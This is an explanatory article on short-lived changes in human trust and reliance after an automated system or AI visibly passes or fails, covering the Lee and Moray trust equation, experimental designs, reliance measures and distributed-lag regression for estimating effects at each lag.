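# Short-lived changes in trust after an automated system visibly passes or fails

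## What trust, reliance and a visible pass or failure mean

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold towards a machine that does part of a job for them, when they depend on it and cannot be sure of the outcome. People who work with the same system over many trials, or repeated rounds of a task, keep revising that attitude. Their trust rises when they see a correct answer and falls when they see a breakdown, and often much of the change is gone a few trials later. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have recorded such shifts since the early 1990s, at first with industrial controllers and later with decision aids and AI systems.

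### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray first recorded the pattern in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump stopped responding accurately to its setting. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) notes that one of these faults lasted a single trial and the other ran through every trial of a day, so the longer one began on trial 40.

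Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply at both faults, and did not recover immediately when the pump did. In his dissertation on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials. According to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, trust fell during a continuous fault until the operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it. Trust could also recover only partly. Lee and See suggest that this is because an operator who has switched a pump to manual no longer sees how the automatic controller would have behaved, and so misses the evidence that it has improved.

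Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the equation for pilots, give its coefficients. Multiplied out, they are:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) + 0.062 × output(t) − 0.013 × output(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it. Output is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is 0 when the pump works and 1 to 4 for errors that average 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects a rating. In words, trust is a little over half of its previous level, plus an amount for how well the plant is running, minus an amount for a fault.

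The plus sign in front of the previous trial's fault represents the rebound in trust. If the smallest fault occurs for one trial and output stays steady, trust falls by 0.74 points on that trial, is still 0.13 points down on the next, and is 0.07 points down on the one after. The largest fault has four times the effect, leaving trust 2.96 points down, then 0.50, then 0.29. A faulty pump usually cuts output as well, and the effect of lost output on trust fades more slowly. Losing ten percentage points of output for one trial lowers trust by 0.62 points at once, and trust is still 0.22 points down a trial later.

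Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding information from two or three trials back had not improved the fit. The previous trust rating already reflects older events, with the influence of each weakening a little every trial, so the result does not show that people forget everything older than the last trial.

The equation fits two of the observations poorly. If a fault continues, trust in the equation settles about one point lower for each step of fault size, and it can recover only if output does. After a one-off fault, trust always recovers fully, so the equation cannot produce the incomplete recoveries that Lee and See describe. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it applies only where somebody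 can measure output and faults. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, doubts that results from process control carry over to consumer products, which people seldom watch as closely and which rarely put them at risk of injury or losing a job. The coefficients are best read as a description of one plant and its inexperienced operators. Later experimenters looked for the sharp drop and slower return in other settings.

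### Attitude, estimate and behaviour

It is not quite clear what those operators were rating. Their instructions listed trust with predictability, dependability and faith as criteria for assessing the plant's performance, and Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording linked the trust ratings to performance. If so, the scores combine the operators' attitude towards the plant with their estimate of how well it works.

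Lee and See distinguish trust from perceived reliability and reliance, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. **Perceived reliability** is a belief, the person's estimate of how often the system is correct. **Trust** is an attitude, the person's expectation that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. **Reliance** is what the person does with the system, such as following its advice, leaving it switched on or not checking it.

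Perceived reliability, trust and reliance can change separately. Suppose an operator thinks the automatic pump delivers the right flow on 95 trials in 100, trusts it and leaves it on. A colleague then shows her a log in which the true figure is 90. Her perceived reliability drops, but if the errors always go the same way and she knows how to correct for them, her trust and her use of the pump may stay the same. If instead her estimate stays at 95 but she must not spoil the next batch, her trust may fall because she has more to lose, while she leaves the pump on because she is even worse at controlling the flow by hand. If she then has to give the heater all her attention, she may stop checking the pump, which increases her reliance on it even though she neither trusts it more nor thinks it more accurate.

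The example is invented, but research supports its parts. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small, unpredictable fault hurt trust more than a large constant one. They also cite experiments in which people with little confidence in their own manual control were more inclined to rely on the automatic controller. In Lee's dissertation, trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers.

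Trust can still be a useful guide to behaviour. In 1996 Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, and found that operators monitored trusted automation less. But trust and behaviour don't always match, so inferring one from the other can mislead, and this remains true with AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Many trust questionnaires also include items on whether the system is reliable, so their scores can mix trust with perceived reliability. A drop in one of the three quantities therefore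 does not establish a drop in the others.

### What people learn from a pass or a failure

A **visible pass** or **visible failure** is an event in which the person sees that the system was right or wrong, or that it met or missed a test. A wrong answer that nobody notices may do damage, but it gives the user no reason to change their mind about the system. Visible events differ in how much a user can sensibly conclude from them about the next trial, which affects how to interpret any later change in trust.

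Laboratory studies mostly give feedback on single answers. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test, choosing which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose once alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final choice was correct. Because there were only two pictures, they could then work out whether the aid had been right. The aid was correct on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. Feedback can also show partial success. In the experiment by Dekarske and colleagues, a simulated search agent reported some or all of the objects it had found, and the screen then displayed the true total.

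When a system's accuracy is steady, a single pass or failure adds little information about it. If a user has seen an aid succeed on 18 of 20 trials and then sees it fail, its observed success rate falls from 90 to 86 per cent. A large fall in trust is hard to justify by that record alone, unless the user suspects that the aid has changed.

That suspicion is reasonable for a fault like the one in the pump. Machines that break often stay broken, so a fault on this trial is evidence about the next one. But the user cannot tell at the time whether the trouble will pass. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the system returns to its earlier capability, from chronic ones, such as a software bug, which lower it permanently. The two may look identical on the trial where the fault appears. The user also has to notice the fault without being told, which depends on how closely they are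 watching, and that depends on how much they trust the system.

A user can also check a system with a question whose answer they already know. A pass on an easy question is weak evidence that the system can do hard work, because a poor system would pass too, but a failure on the same question is alarming. People seem to reason this way. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work from 2006 in which operators judged automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at difficult ones, and Everett and colleagues report the same tendency for algorithms. Test questions, unlike ordinary feedback, are chosen by someone, so their pass rate may not match the system's accuracy on the job. A user who treats them as a sample of everyday performance could overestimate or underestimate that accuracy.

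A certificate that someone has verified the system is an unusual case because its reader may not have seen any of the system's answers. The user learns that the system met a standard, but must also trust the standard and the inspector. Lee and See note that people do base trust on rules, category membership and reputation, and that such trust can be fragile when a situation departs from normal operation. If the verification was sound, it applies to every later trial within the conditions it covered, so users who believe the certificate have reason to raise their expectations and keep them raised. If trust jumped when the certificate appeared and then fell back over the next ten trials without any failures, the certificate's content would not explain the fall.

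### The local effect

The **local effect** of a visible pass or failure is the change in trust or reliance over the few trials after it, compared with what would have happened without it. The number of trials since the event is the lag. Lag 1 is the next trial, and a rating taken straight after the event, on the same trial, has lag 0. For trust, then:

local effect at a given lag = trust observed at that lag − trust expected on the same trial had the event not occurred

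The second term, the rating the participant would have given without the event, cannot be observed. Comparing ratings before and after the event can mislead because trust was often already changing. Suppose a participant's ratings have been climbing by 0.1 points a trial and reach 7.0 on trial 25. The pump fails on trial 26 and the rating drops to 5.6. The before-and-after difference is 1.4 points, but without the fault the rating would have been 7.1, so the local effect is −1.5. On trial 30 the rating is back at 7.0 and the participant appears to have recovered fully, but a third of the effect remains because the rating would have reached 7.5 had the climb continued.

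In a lasting change, the gap between the two terms does not close as the lag grows. *Most people don't trust automation*, an undated post on a Dalhousie University blog, describes an extreme case in which users' trust kept falling throughout 300 trials, even after the automation had become fully reliable. The study gave users no direct feedback on performance, and its researchers suspect that people who had dismissed the system early no longer checked whether it was improving. In the plant's second fault, the pump kept failing, so low trust on later trials was partly a response to new failures. We therefore can't tell from it how long the first failure alone would have affected trust. An experimenter can see a local effect fade only if the system returns to its earlier performance.

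An **overall trust measure** is one score for a whole session, such as a closing questionnaire or an average over all trials. Yang and colleagues observe that most earlier studies relied on questionnaires at the end of the experiment, and that two people can have the same trust at one moment even though their trust changes quite differently over time. Averaging over all trials can also hide a brief change. In Lee and Moray's equation, the smallest one-trial fault lowers trust by about one rating point in total, summed over all the trials it affects, which lowers the average for a 50-trial session by only about 0.02 points.

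Measuring a local effect means finding both how far trust moves after a visible pass or failure and how long the change lasts. The duration is often given as a half-life, the number of trials after which half of the local effect is left. A study can measure the size of the change without measuring its duration. Yang and colleagues, for example, defined each adjustment as the rating after one trial minus the rating after the trial before. This captures the immediate movement, but a single adjustment doesn't show whether a drop vanishes within three trials or persists to the end of the session.

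## Designing the trials and choosing what to record

A local effect may disappear within a few trials, and no later analysis can recover it if the experimenter arranged those trials badly. The experimenter therefore has to make most of the important choices before the study starts, beginning with whether the person or the system answers first.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

In a one-step trial, the user sees the problem and the system's advice together and gives one answer. In a two-step trial, the user answers alone, then sees the advice and answers again. Psychologists call the two-step design the judge-advisor system, and it is common in research on AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, asked participants for a prediction and a confidence rating, showed them an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then asked for their prediction and confidence again.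 Participants also had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which made the advice hard to skip.

The one-step trial is quicker and closer to how people use many AI products, but it doesn't show clearly how much they rely on the AI. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that a user who ends up with the AI's answer may have taken its advice or may have thought of the same answer anyway. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both agree with an AI on 73 per cent of trials. Ana would have given the AI's answer unprompted on 70 per cent of trials, and she switches to it on 10 per cent of the rest. Ben would have given it unprompted on only 40 per cent and switches on 55 per cent of the rest, so he relies on the advice far more than Ana does.

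A two-step trial shows the difference directly, but asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Some designers ask for a first answer because they want that change. *Thinking Twice* (2026) predicted that people would solve more brain teasers with generative AI if they first tried alone. A 2021 experiment found that giving a first answer reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice.

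Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They analysed responses from 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for four students. The two-step group accepted wrong advice more often than the one-step group. They also agreed with the AI slightly more overall, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. The participants' answers had no real consequences, so the result may not hold where mistakes have serious consequences.

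The workflow had no overall effect on reported trust, but it changed the effect of explanations. On a five-point scale, people who saw explanations reported more trust than those who did not in the two-step group (3.34 against 3.20) and less in the one-step group (3.09 against 3.25). A result from one workflow may therefore not apply to the other.

The problem is smaller for a local effect. If every participant uses the two-step workflow, its general influence on reliance is present both with and without the event, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. The workflow could still change how strongly people react to a failure. Spillner and colleagues could not test this because they never told participants during the task whether an answer was right.

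Where a first answer would spoil the task, Tejeda and colleagues offer a way round it. Their participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, with AI advice in some blocks of trials and without it in others. The unaided blocks show how often people get an image right alone. Their model assumes that people keep an answer that matches the advice, and otherwise switch with some probability. When the AI is right, this gives:

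P(correct with advice) = P(correct alone) + [1 − P(correct alone)] × P(switch)

If people get 60 per cent of such images right alone and 80 per cent with advice, they must be switching on half of the trials where they would have been wrong. The full model also allows for each person's ability, the difficulty of each image and the confidence of both parties. Its estimates closely tracked the switching observed in a separate two-step experiment. But the method infers switching from many trials at once, so an experimenter following a local effect would need enough data for a separate estimate at every lag. The two-step trial is therefore usually the better choice.

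*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used trials with three stages. The user first answers alone. The user then sees the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gives a final answer. Last, the user learns whether both answers were right and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each participant was given 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Because the rating follows the outcome, it measures trust at lag 0, but a change in reliance can't be seen until the next trial, at lag 1.

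### Placing the failures and passes

Srinivasan and Thomason placed failures at random. For each problem, a program drew a confidence level between 50 and 95 per cent and made the AI correct with that probability. The AI was right 71 per cent of the time. This design suited their aim of relating levels of trust to reliance, but it makes the effect of a single failure hard to trace. At that accuracy, a failure has only about a 36 per cent chance of being followed by three passes in a row. Failures were also more likely when the AI had stated low confidence, so users often had some warning.

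Scripting the sequence avoids such clusters but creates other problems if everyone gets the same script. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, to judge AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Each participant saw one of two fixed series. In both, the AI was right about the first four patients and wrong about the next two, so everyone met the first failure at the fifth patient. If trust changed afterwards, the cause could be the failure, the particular patients or the time spent on the task. Choudhury and colleagues therefore treat their results on correctness as associations, not causal effects.

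Their script also combines the first failure with a lasting drop in reliability. After four correct recommendations, only six of the remaining 17 were right. As with the pump's second fault, the later failures would obscure how long the first one alone affected trust. Experimenters can study lasting differences in reliability separately, by comparing whole blocks of trials. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), for instance, the system was right on 60 per cent of trials in some blocks and 90 per cent in others. The researchers predicted a stronger brain response to errors in the more reliable blocks, where people would expect them less. Background reliability may therefore change how people react to a single failure, so it should stay constant around the event.

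The questions that follow an event need to be chosen as carefully as the event itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. For some students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four trials, and they saw the correct answer after each one. When these students disagreed with the assistant, they adopted its answer 56 per cent of the time on trial 1, but only 35 per cent on trial 4 and then 61 per cent on trial 5.

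The rise on the fifth trial may not show a rapid recovery of reliance, because the experimenters had chosen questions on which each student felt very sure for the first four trials and one on which the student felt unsure for the fifth. Average confidence before the discussion was 91 per cent on the earlier questions and 21 per cent on the last. Jones and colleagues think the low confidence probably explains the rise, and warn against comparing the two kinds of trial directly.

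Pretesting the questions and rotating them between participants prevents this. The face-judging experiment in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) used two versions of a set of 80 faces, and any face that came with correct guidance in one version came with incorrect guidance in the other. An experimenter interested in local effects can similarly rotate questions through the trials after an event, so that no question always falls at lag 1.

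The following invented sequence of 40 two-step trials puts these points together. Chance decides which of three groups a participant joins.

| Trials | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | System correct; outcome hidden on 3 trials | Same | Same |
| 13 | Visible failure | Visible pass | System correct, outcome hidden |
| 14–26 | System correct; outcome hidden on 3 trials | Same | Same |
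| 27 | Visible pass | Visible failure | System correct, outcome hidden |
| 28–40 | System correct; outcome hidden on 3 trials | Same | Same |

A visible pass can change trust just as a visible failure can, so the study needs a group that sees neither on trial 13. Comparing Groups A and B shows the difference in trust after a failure and after a pass, but not how much of that difference comes from each. Group C does not learn the outcome of trial 13, so it provides the baseline for measuring each effect. Hiding a few other outcomes keeps that trial from standing out.

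The experimenter rotates the questions through several orders, each used equally often in every group, so that all groups get the same questions on any given trial. The experimenter can also shift the sequence of events by a trial or two for some participants, so that the first event does not always fall on trial 13. Trials 14 to 26 give the effect of the first event time to fade. With a half-life of two trials, about 1 per cent of the effect would remain by trial 26, but with a half-life of five trials, about 16 per cent would. The groups should therefore have similar ratings just before trial 27. If they do not, the second event comes too soon, and only the first gives a clean measurement.

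This design has limits too. The system is right on at least 39 of 40 trials, so the results would apply to a very reliable system. To study a less reliable system, the experimenter could add the same few failures to all three groups, well away from trials 13 and 27. If trust recovers in Group A after the failure, it may be because users have seen more passes or because time has gone by. Hiding all outcomes for the first five trials after the event, in every group, would help separate these explanations.

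### What the user finds out

A trial cannot test the short-lived effect of a failure on trust if nobody notices the failure. Steady trust afterwards does not show that users are forgiving, because they had nothing to react to. If only some users notice, the average change understates how strongly those users reacted. For example, if trust falls by one rating point among the 40 per cent who notice and does not change among the rest, the average fall is only 0.4 points.

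The safest design gives participants full feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason displayed the correct answer and stated separately whether the user and the AI had been right, so participants did not have to work it out. Jones and colleagues found that people learned about the assistant only when they received feedback. With feedback, people followed a consistently helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

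An experimenter who withholds feedback cannot assume that participants will recognize when the assistant is right or wrong, even on questions they feel sure about. Half of the high-confidence questions that Jones and colleagues selected were ones the student had got wrong. On those, the student would take a correct answer from the assistant as a failure and a wrong one as a pass.

Outcomes that depend partly on luck are also poor signals of whether a system has failed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians saw 60 fictional patients whom an AI had classified as more or less likely to benefit from a treatment. One patient's failure to improve does not prove the classification wrong, because even an accurate probability allows for exceptions. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. A sequence like this can show how beliefs build up over many cases,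 but the AI does not clearly fail on any single trial.

Disagreement with the system is a separate case. Roeder and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical brain activity from the scalps of 34 people. Participants judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, and after each judgement saw what they believed was an AI's independent verdict. The verdicts actually came from a program that agreed with them on 75 per cent of trials and disagreed on a random 25 per cent. Disagreement produced a distinct brain response within about a third of a second.

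That was not necessarily a response to a failure. The program's verdict depended on the participant's answer, not on the face, and participants were right only about half the time. So when the two disagreed, the program was about as likely to be right as wrong, and nobody told the participants which. Some may have thought that the AI had made a mistake, others that they had. One of the paper's reviewers objected that such disagreements give participants no information about their own performance. Roeder and colleagues accept this, but argue that what matters is whether people believed the AI was genuine and took the task seriously. That is a fair defence of a study of how people react to being contradicted, which happens often in work where the correct answer is never revealed, but it does not make a disagreement a visible failure.

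### What to record on each trial

No single measure covers trust, perceived reliability and reliance. The table lists six measures that an experimenter can take repeatedly, and the trials that can count towards each.

| Measure | What it captures | Formula | Eligible trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Trust | The number the user gives, such as 0 to 10 | Every trial with a rating |
| Probability judgement | Perceived reliability | The user's stated chance that the system's next answer will be correct | Every trial with a judgement |
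| Agreement | Reliance, mixed with shared opinion | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers given with advice | Every trial with advice and an answer |
| Switching | Reliance | Changes to the system's answer ÷ trials on which the first answer differed from it | Two-step trials with initial disagreement |
| Weight of advice | Reliance | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | Two-step trials with numerical answers, where advice and first answer differ |
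| Monitoring | Reliance; more checking means less reliance | Checks made ÷ chances to check | Trials on which the user could check the system |

A one-item trust rating takes a few seconds, so it suits a long sequence of trials. Scharowski and colleagues (2025) note that trust researchers often use single items or write their own questionnaires. A single item is noisy because no other rating on the trial can offset a careless click or an odd reading of the question. Choudhury and colleagues averaged three items, but for one of them people rated how likely they were to act on the recommendation, so the trust score included intended reliance.

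The wording and timing of the trust question can also hide a short-lived change. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users to rate their trust based on all interactions so far. A user who took this literally would give trial 20 only a twentieth of the weight, however alarming it was. Asking how much the user trusts the system right now avoids this. Choudhury and colleagues collected ratings before revealing whether the recommendation was correct, so a failure could not affect a rating until the next trial, when the user was already looking at a new recommendation. Roeder and colleagues collected a rating only after each block of 28 trials, which is too seldom to catch a change lasting three or four trials.

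An experimenter can compare a user's probability judgement with the system's record, but cannot do this with a trust rating. If a single failure late in a session lowers the user's estimate from 90 to 60 per cent, the experimenter can see that the fall is larger than the record alone justifies. But the judgement measures perceived reliability, and trust can change even when perceived reliability does not. The experimenter should ask for the judgement before the next problem appears, or the answer will partly reflect how hard that problem looks.

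Agreement can be measured in any workflow and uses nearly every trial, but it counts people as relying on the AI even when they reached the same answer on their own. In the two-step group studied by Spillner and colleagues, people whose first answers often matched the AI's could show high agreement while rarely switching answers. Missing answers can distort the agreement rate further. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, though a participant who ran out of time may not have rejected anything. Leaving such trials out and reporting how many there were would be safer.

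Measuring only switches excludes cases where the user and the AI already agreed, but it also discards most of the data. On the science questions used by Srinivasan and Thomason, people working alone were right 67 per cent of the time, so with two options a correct AI disagrees with only about a third of them. Of 120 participants at lag 1, roughly 40 would count, all of whom would have just answered the question wrong. A failure may also make users work harder on their initial answer to the next question, which changes who is eligible.

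Some users would switch answers without any advice, because unsure people change their minds. Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a baseline switch rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the user's confidence in their first answer from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance, and someone with a confidence of 0.2 would switch 40 per cent of the time. They also recorded how far confidence moved towards the assistant's answer, which captures changes too small to produce a switch. A user who goes from 60 per cent sure of one option to 20 per cent sure of the other has moved 80 points on a 200-point scale.

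Weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical answers. If a user first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. If the advice had been 102 and the final answer 105, the weight would be 2.5, and a few such trials can dominate an average. Experimenters should decide in advance how far the advice must be from the first answer and how to treat weights below 0 or above 1.

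The formula also assumes a single adviser. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts before and after seeing advice, which in some rounds came from two AI systems at once. In certain rounds the experimenters placed the two recommendations on opposite sides of the true outcome. A participant whose first forecast lies between the recommendations cannot move towards one without moving away from the other, so calculating a separate weight for each would be misleading.

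Researchers measure monitoring by counting how often people check the system or by tracking where they look. This is useful when the system acts by itself and users give no answers of their own, as with the pumps in the pasteurisation plant. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) used changes in visual attention to look for distrust in participants who knew they were only meant to imagine that the classifications came from an AI. Attention is an indirect sign of distrust, because people also check less when they are busy and more when a display is interesting. Monitoring can also change the sequence of events that users see, since a user who checks more after one failure will notice more of the later ones.

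The main reason to record both trust ratings and behaviour is that they need not change together. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only .25 between reported trust and either agreement or switching. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and switching, but they calculated these from averages across all trials with the same trust rating, which removes most of the variation between people and trials. These pooled correlations suggest that a large group with high ratings will switch more often than one with low ratings, but they cannot be used to predict confidently what one person will do on one trial.

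### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust without ratings, using details from the record of each session, such as the AI's recent successes. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of about .5 with the trust users reported. For now, experimenters who want to know about trust still have to ask. But asking after every trial may prompt people to think about the system's reliability when they otherwise would not, and so change how much they rely on it.

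Psychologists call this risk the question-behaviour effect. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for it among 149 people who classified patterns with an AI's help. Participants filled in either a short or a long trust questionnaire, either before the first block of trials or before the second. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. This is reassuring about an occasional questionnaire, but less so about a rating on every trial, when people are asked dozens of times and sometimes directly after a failure.

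Srinivasan and Thomason came closer to that case. On the science questions, people who rated their trust after every problem switched to the AI's answer on 48.6 per cent of the trials where they had disagreed with it, compared with 49.9 per cent for people who gave no ratings. The two groups accepted wrong advice on 34.8 and 37.2 per cent of such trials respectively. The differences are small, but the paper gives no significance test for them. If each group had 30 people, as in the paper's other experiments with this task, each switching rate would be based on roughly 400 trials. The true difference could then easily be six or seven points in either direction, and more once we allow for the similarity between trials from the same person.

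The comparison also averages over the whole session. Ratings might make people more cautious only just after a failure, which would barely show up in the average. In the 40-trial sequence above, an experimenter could test this by having half of each group rate their trust on every trial and the other half never rate it. If switching at lags 1 to 5 after the failure is similar in both halves, the ratings are probably harmless.

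The trust ratings should not trigger any changes during the trials, because such changes can affect how much people rely on the AI. In most of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used the ratings to change the AI's behaviour. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, and when trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In one experiment with a real language model, people with low trust rejected 44.4 per cent of correct advice with these additions and 65.1 per cent without them. People with high trust accepted 42.4 per cent of wrong advice with the additions and 56.4 per cent without them. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help.

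Such interventions may well be useful in a product, but they would confound a measurement of fading. When a failure pushes some users below the threshold, their next piece of advice comes with an explanation, and their reliance rises. The experimenter would see a quick recovery at lag 1 but could not tell how much of it would have happened without the explanation.

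## Estimating the change over the next few trials

The 40-trial sequence above lets an analyst compare people who have just seen a failure with people who have reached the same trial without one. The local effect on reliance at lag k is the difference between them:

effect at lag k = mean reliance k trials after a failure − mean reliance at the same position in matched sequences without the failure

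Matched sequences have the same mix of questions at each position and the same passes and failures apart from the one being studied, and each participant gets a sequence at random. For the first failure in the 40-trial design, the effect at lag 1 is Group A's mean reliance on trial 14 minus that of Group C, which saw no failure. The effect at lag 2 uses trial 15, and so on.

Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, define such effects more generally. They compare one person's outcomes on one trial under two sequences of events that are identical up to some point and then differ. An experimenter can estimate only the average of such comparisons over many people or trials. Under this definition, the analyst also has to specify what comes after the failure. The effect of a failure three trials ago may be quite different if two more failures have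 followed it.

### An invented example

Suppose that 70 per cent of users follow a system's advice on any trial when they have not recently seen a failure. After a visible failure, 52, 60, 65, 68 and 70 per cent follow it on the next five trials, respectively. These numbers are invented.

| Lag | Reliance without a failure | Reliance after a failure | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
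| 1 | 70% | 52% | −18 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | −5 |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The effects add up to −35 points, so 100 users would follow 35 fewer recommendations in total over the five trials. The half-life is the number of trials the effect takes to shrink from −18 at lag 1 to −9. The effect is −10 at lag 2 and −5 at lag 3, and a straight line between them reaches −9 at about lag 2.2, so the half-life is roughly 1.2 trials.

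The average over the five trials is 63 per cent, 7 points below normal. A drop of 7 points on every trial would give the same average, and so would a drop of 35 points on one trial and none on the others. The repeated drop would suggest that users had lasting doubts about the system, while the single drop would suggest that they were startled but recovered at once. Only separate estimates for each trial can distinguish these cases.

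Psychologists have drawn similar curves for people's own errors. *Dynamic Sensorimotor Planning during Long-Term Sequence Learning*, a 2012 study, plotted average reaction time against the number of trials since a mistake. By the end of training, a single error could slow up to four later responses in a practised sequence, but the same people showed no such pattern when the order was random.

Estimating the change separately at each lag takes many participants. If 100 people in each group give one yes-or-no answer per trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −31 to −5 points at lag 1 and from about −23 to +3 at lag 2. At lag 2, the study could not distinguish a real 10-point drop from no drop at all. Narrowing each interval to 5 points either side would take about 700 people per group. It would take three times as many if the analysis could use only trials on which the user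 and the system first disagreed, and these were a third of the total.

With a small sample, an analyst can use a randomisation test, which Bojinov and colleagues also describe. If the failure affected nobody, each person would have behaved the same way in either group. The analyst can therefore shuffle the group labels thousands of times and recalculate the difference after each shuffle. If only one shuffle in 100 produces a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

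### The same estimate as a regression

Comparing group averages is enough when each person sees one well-separated failure. A regression can also handle sessions with several failures and questions of unequal difficulty:

reliance(i,t) = person(i) + difficulty(q) + trial(t) + β₁ × failure(i,t−1) + β₂ × failure(i,t−2) + … + β₅ × failure(i,t−5) + error(i,t)

On the left is the reliance of person i on trial t, for example 100 if they followed the advice and 0 if they did not. The other terms work as follows:

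- **person(i)** is that person's usual level of reliance. It keeps a habitually sceptical user from looking like someone who has just lost trust.
- **difficulty(q)** adjusts for question q, which the person faces on trial t. The analyst can estimate a separate value for every question, or use the share of people who answered it correctly without advice.
- **trial(t)** captures whatever changes for everyone as the session goes on, such as growing familiarity or tiredness.
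- **failure(i,t−k)** is 1 if the person saw a failure k trials earlier and 0 otherwise.
- **β₁ to β₅** are the effects at lags 1 to 5. In the invented example they would be −18, −10, −5, −2 and 0.
- **error(i,t)** is everything else. One person's errors tend to resemble each other, so the analyst should calculate standard errors that treat all of that person's trials as a cluster.

Suppose the person, question and trial terms for one case add up to 64 per cent. If the person saw a failure two trials ago, the equation predicts 54 per cent. The failure value is 0 for both visible passes and trials with hidden outcomes, so separating them requires a second set of coefficients for visible passes.

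Economists call this a distributed-lag regression. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) notes that researchers sometimes add leads, which are coefficients for the trials before the event. Leads are a useful check here because a surprise failure cannot change what people did earlier, so they should be close to zero. If reliance is already 8 points down on the trial before the failure, something else has probably lowered it.

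If a fixed script shows everyone their only failure on the same trial, a regression cannot separate the effect of the failure from the effect of trial number, because the trial and failure terms coincide. Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly have a related problem, because being interviewed can change people's answers. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) proves that a regression can show a false trend before the event when every event falls a fixed number of interviews after a person joins. The comparison group and shifted events in the 40-trial design avoid the problem.

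When a session has several failures, some trials come soon after two of them. If failures occur on trials 10 and 12, trial 13 is at lag 3 from the first and lag 1 from the second. With the invented effects of 5 points at lag 3 and 18 points at lag 1, reliance on trial 13 would be down 23 points. An analyst who averaged all the trials at lag 1 would attribute the whole drop to the second failure, but the regression divides it between the two.

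*Unfold* (Ehinger and Dimigen, 2019) presents software that applies the same method to EEG recordings, where the brain's response to a picture often overlaps with its response to pressing a button. The method works only if the spacing of events varies. If a system failed on every third trial throughout a session, every trial at lag 1 would also be at lag 4, and the method could not separate the two effects.

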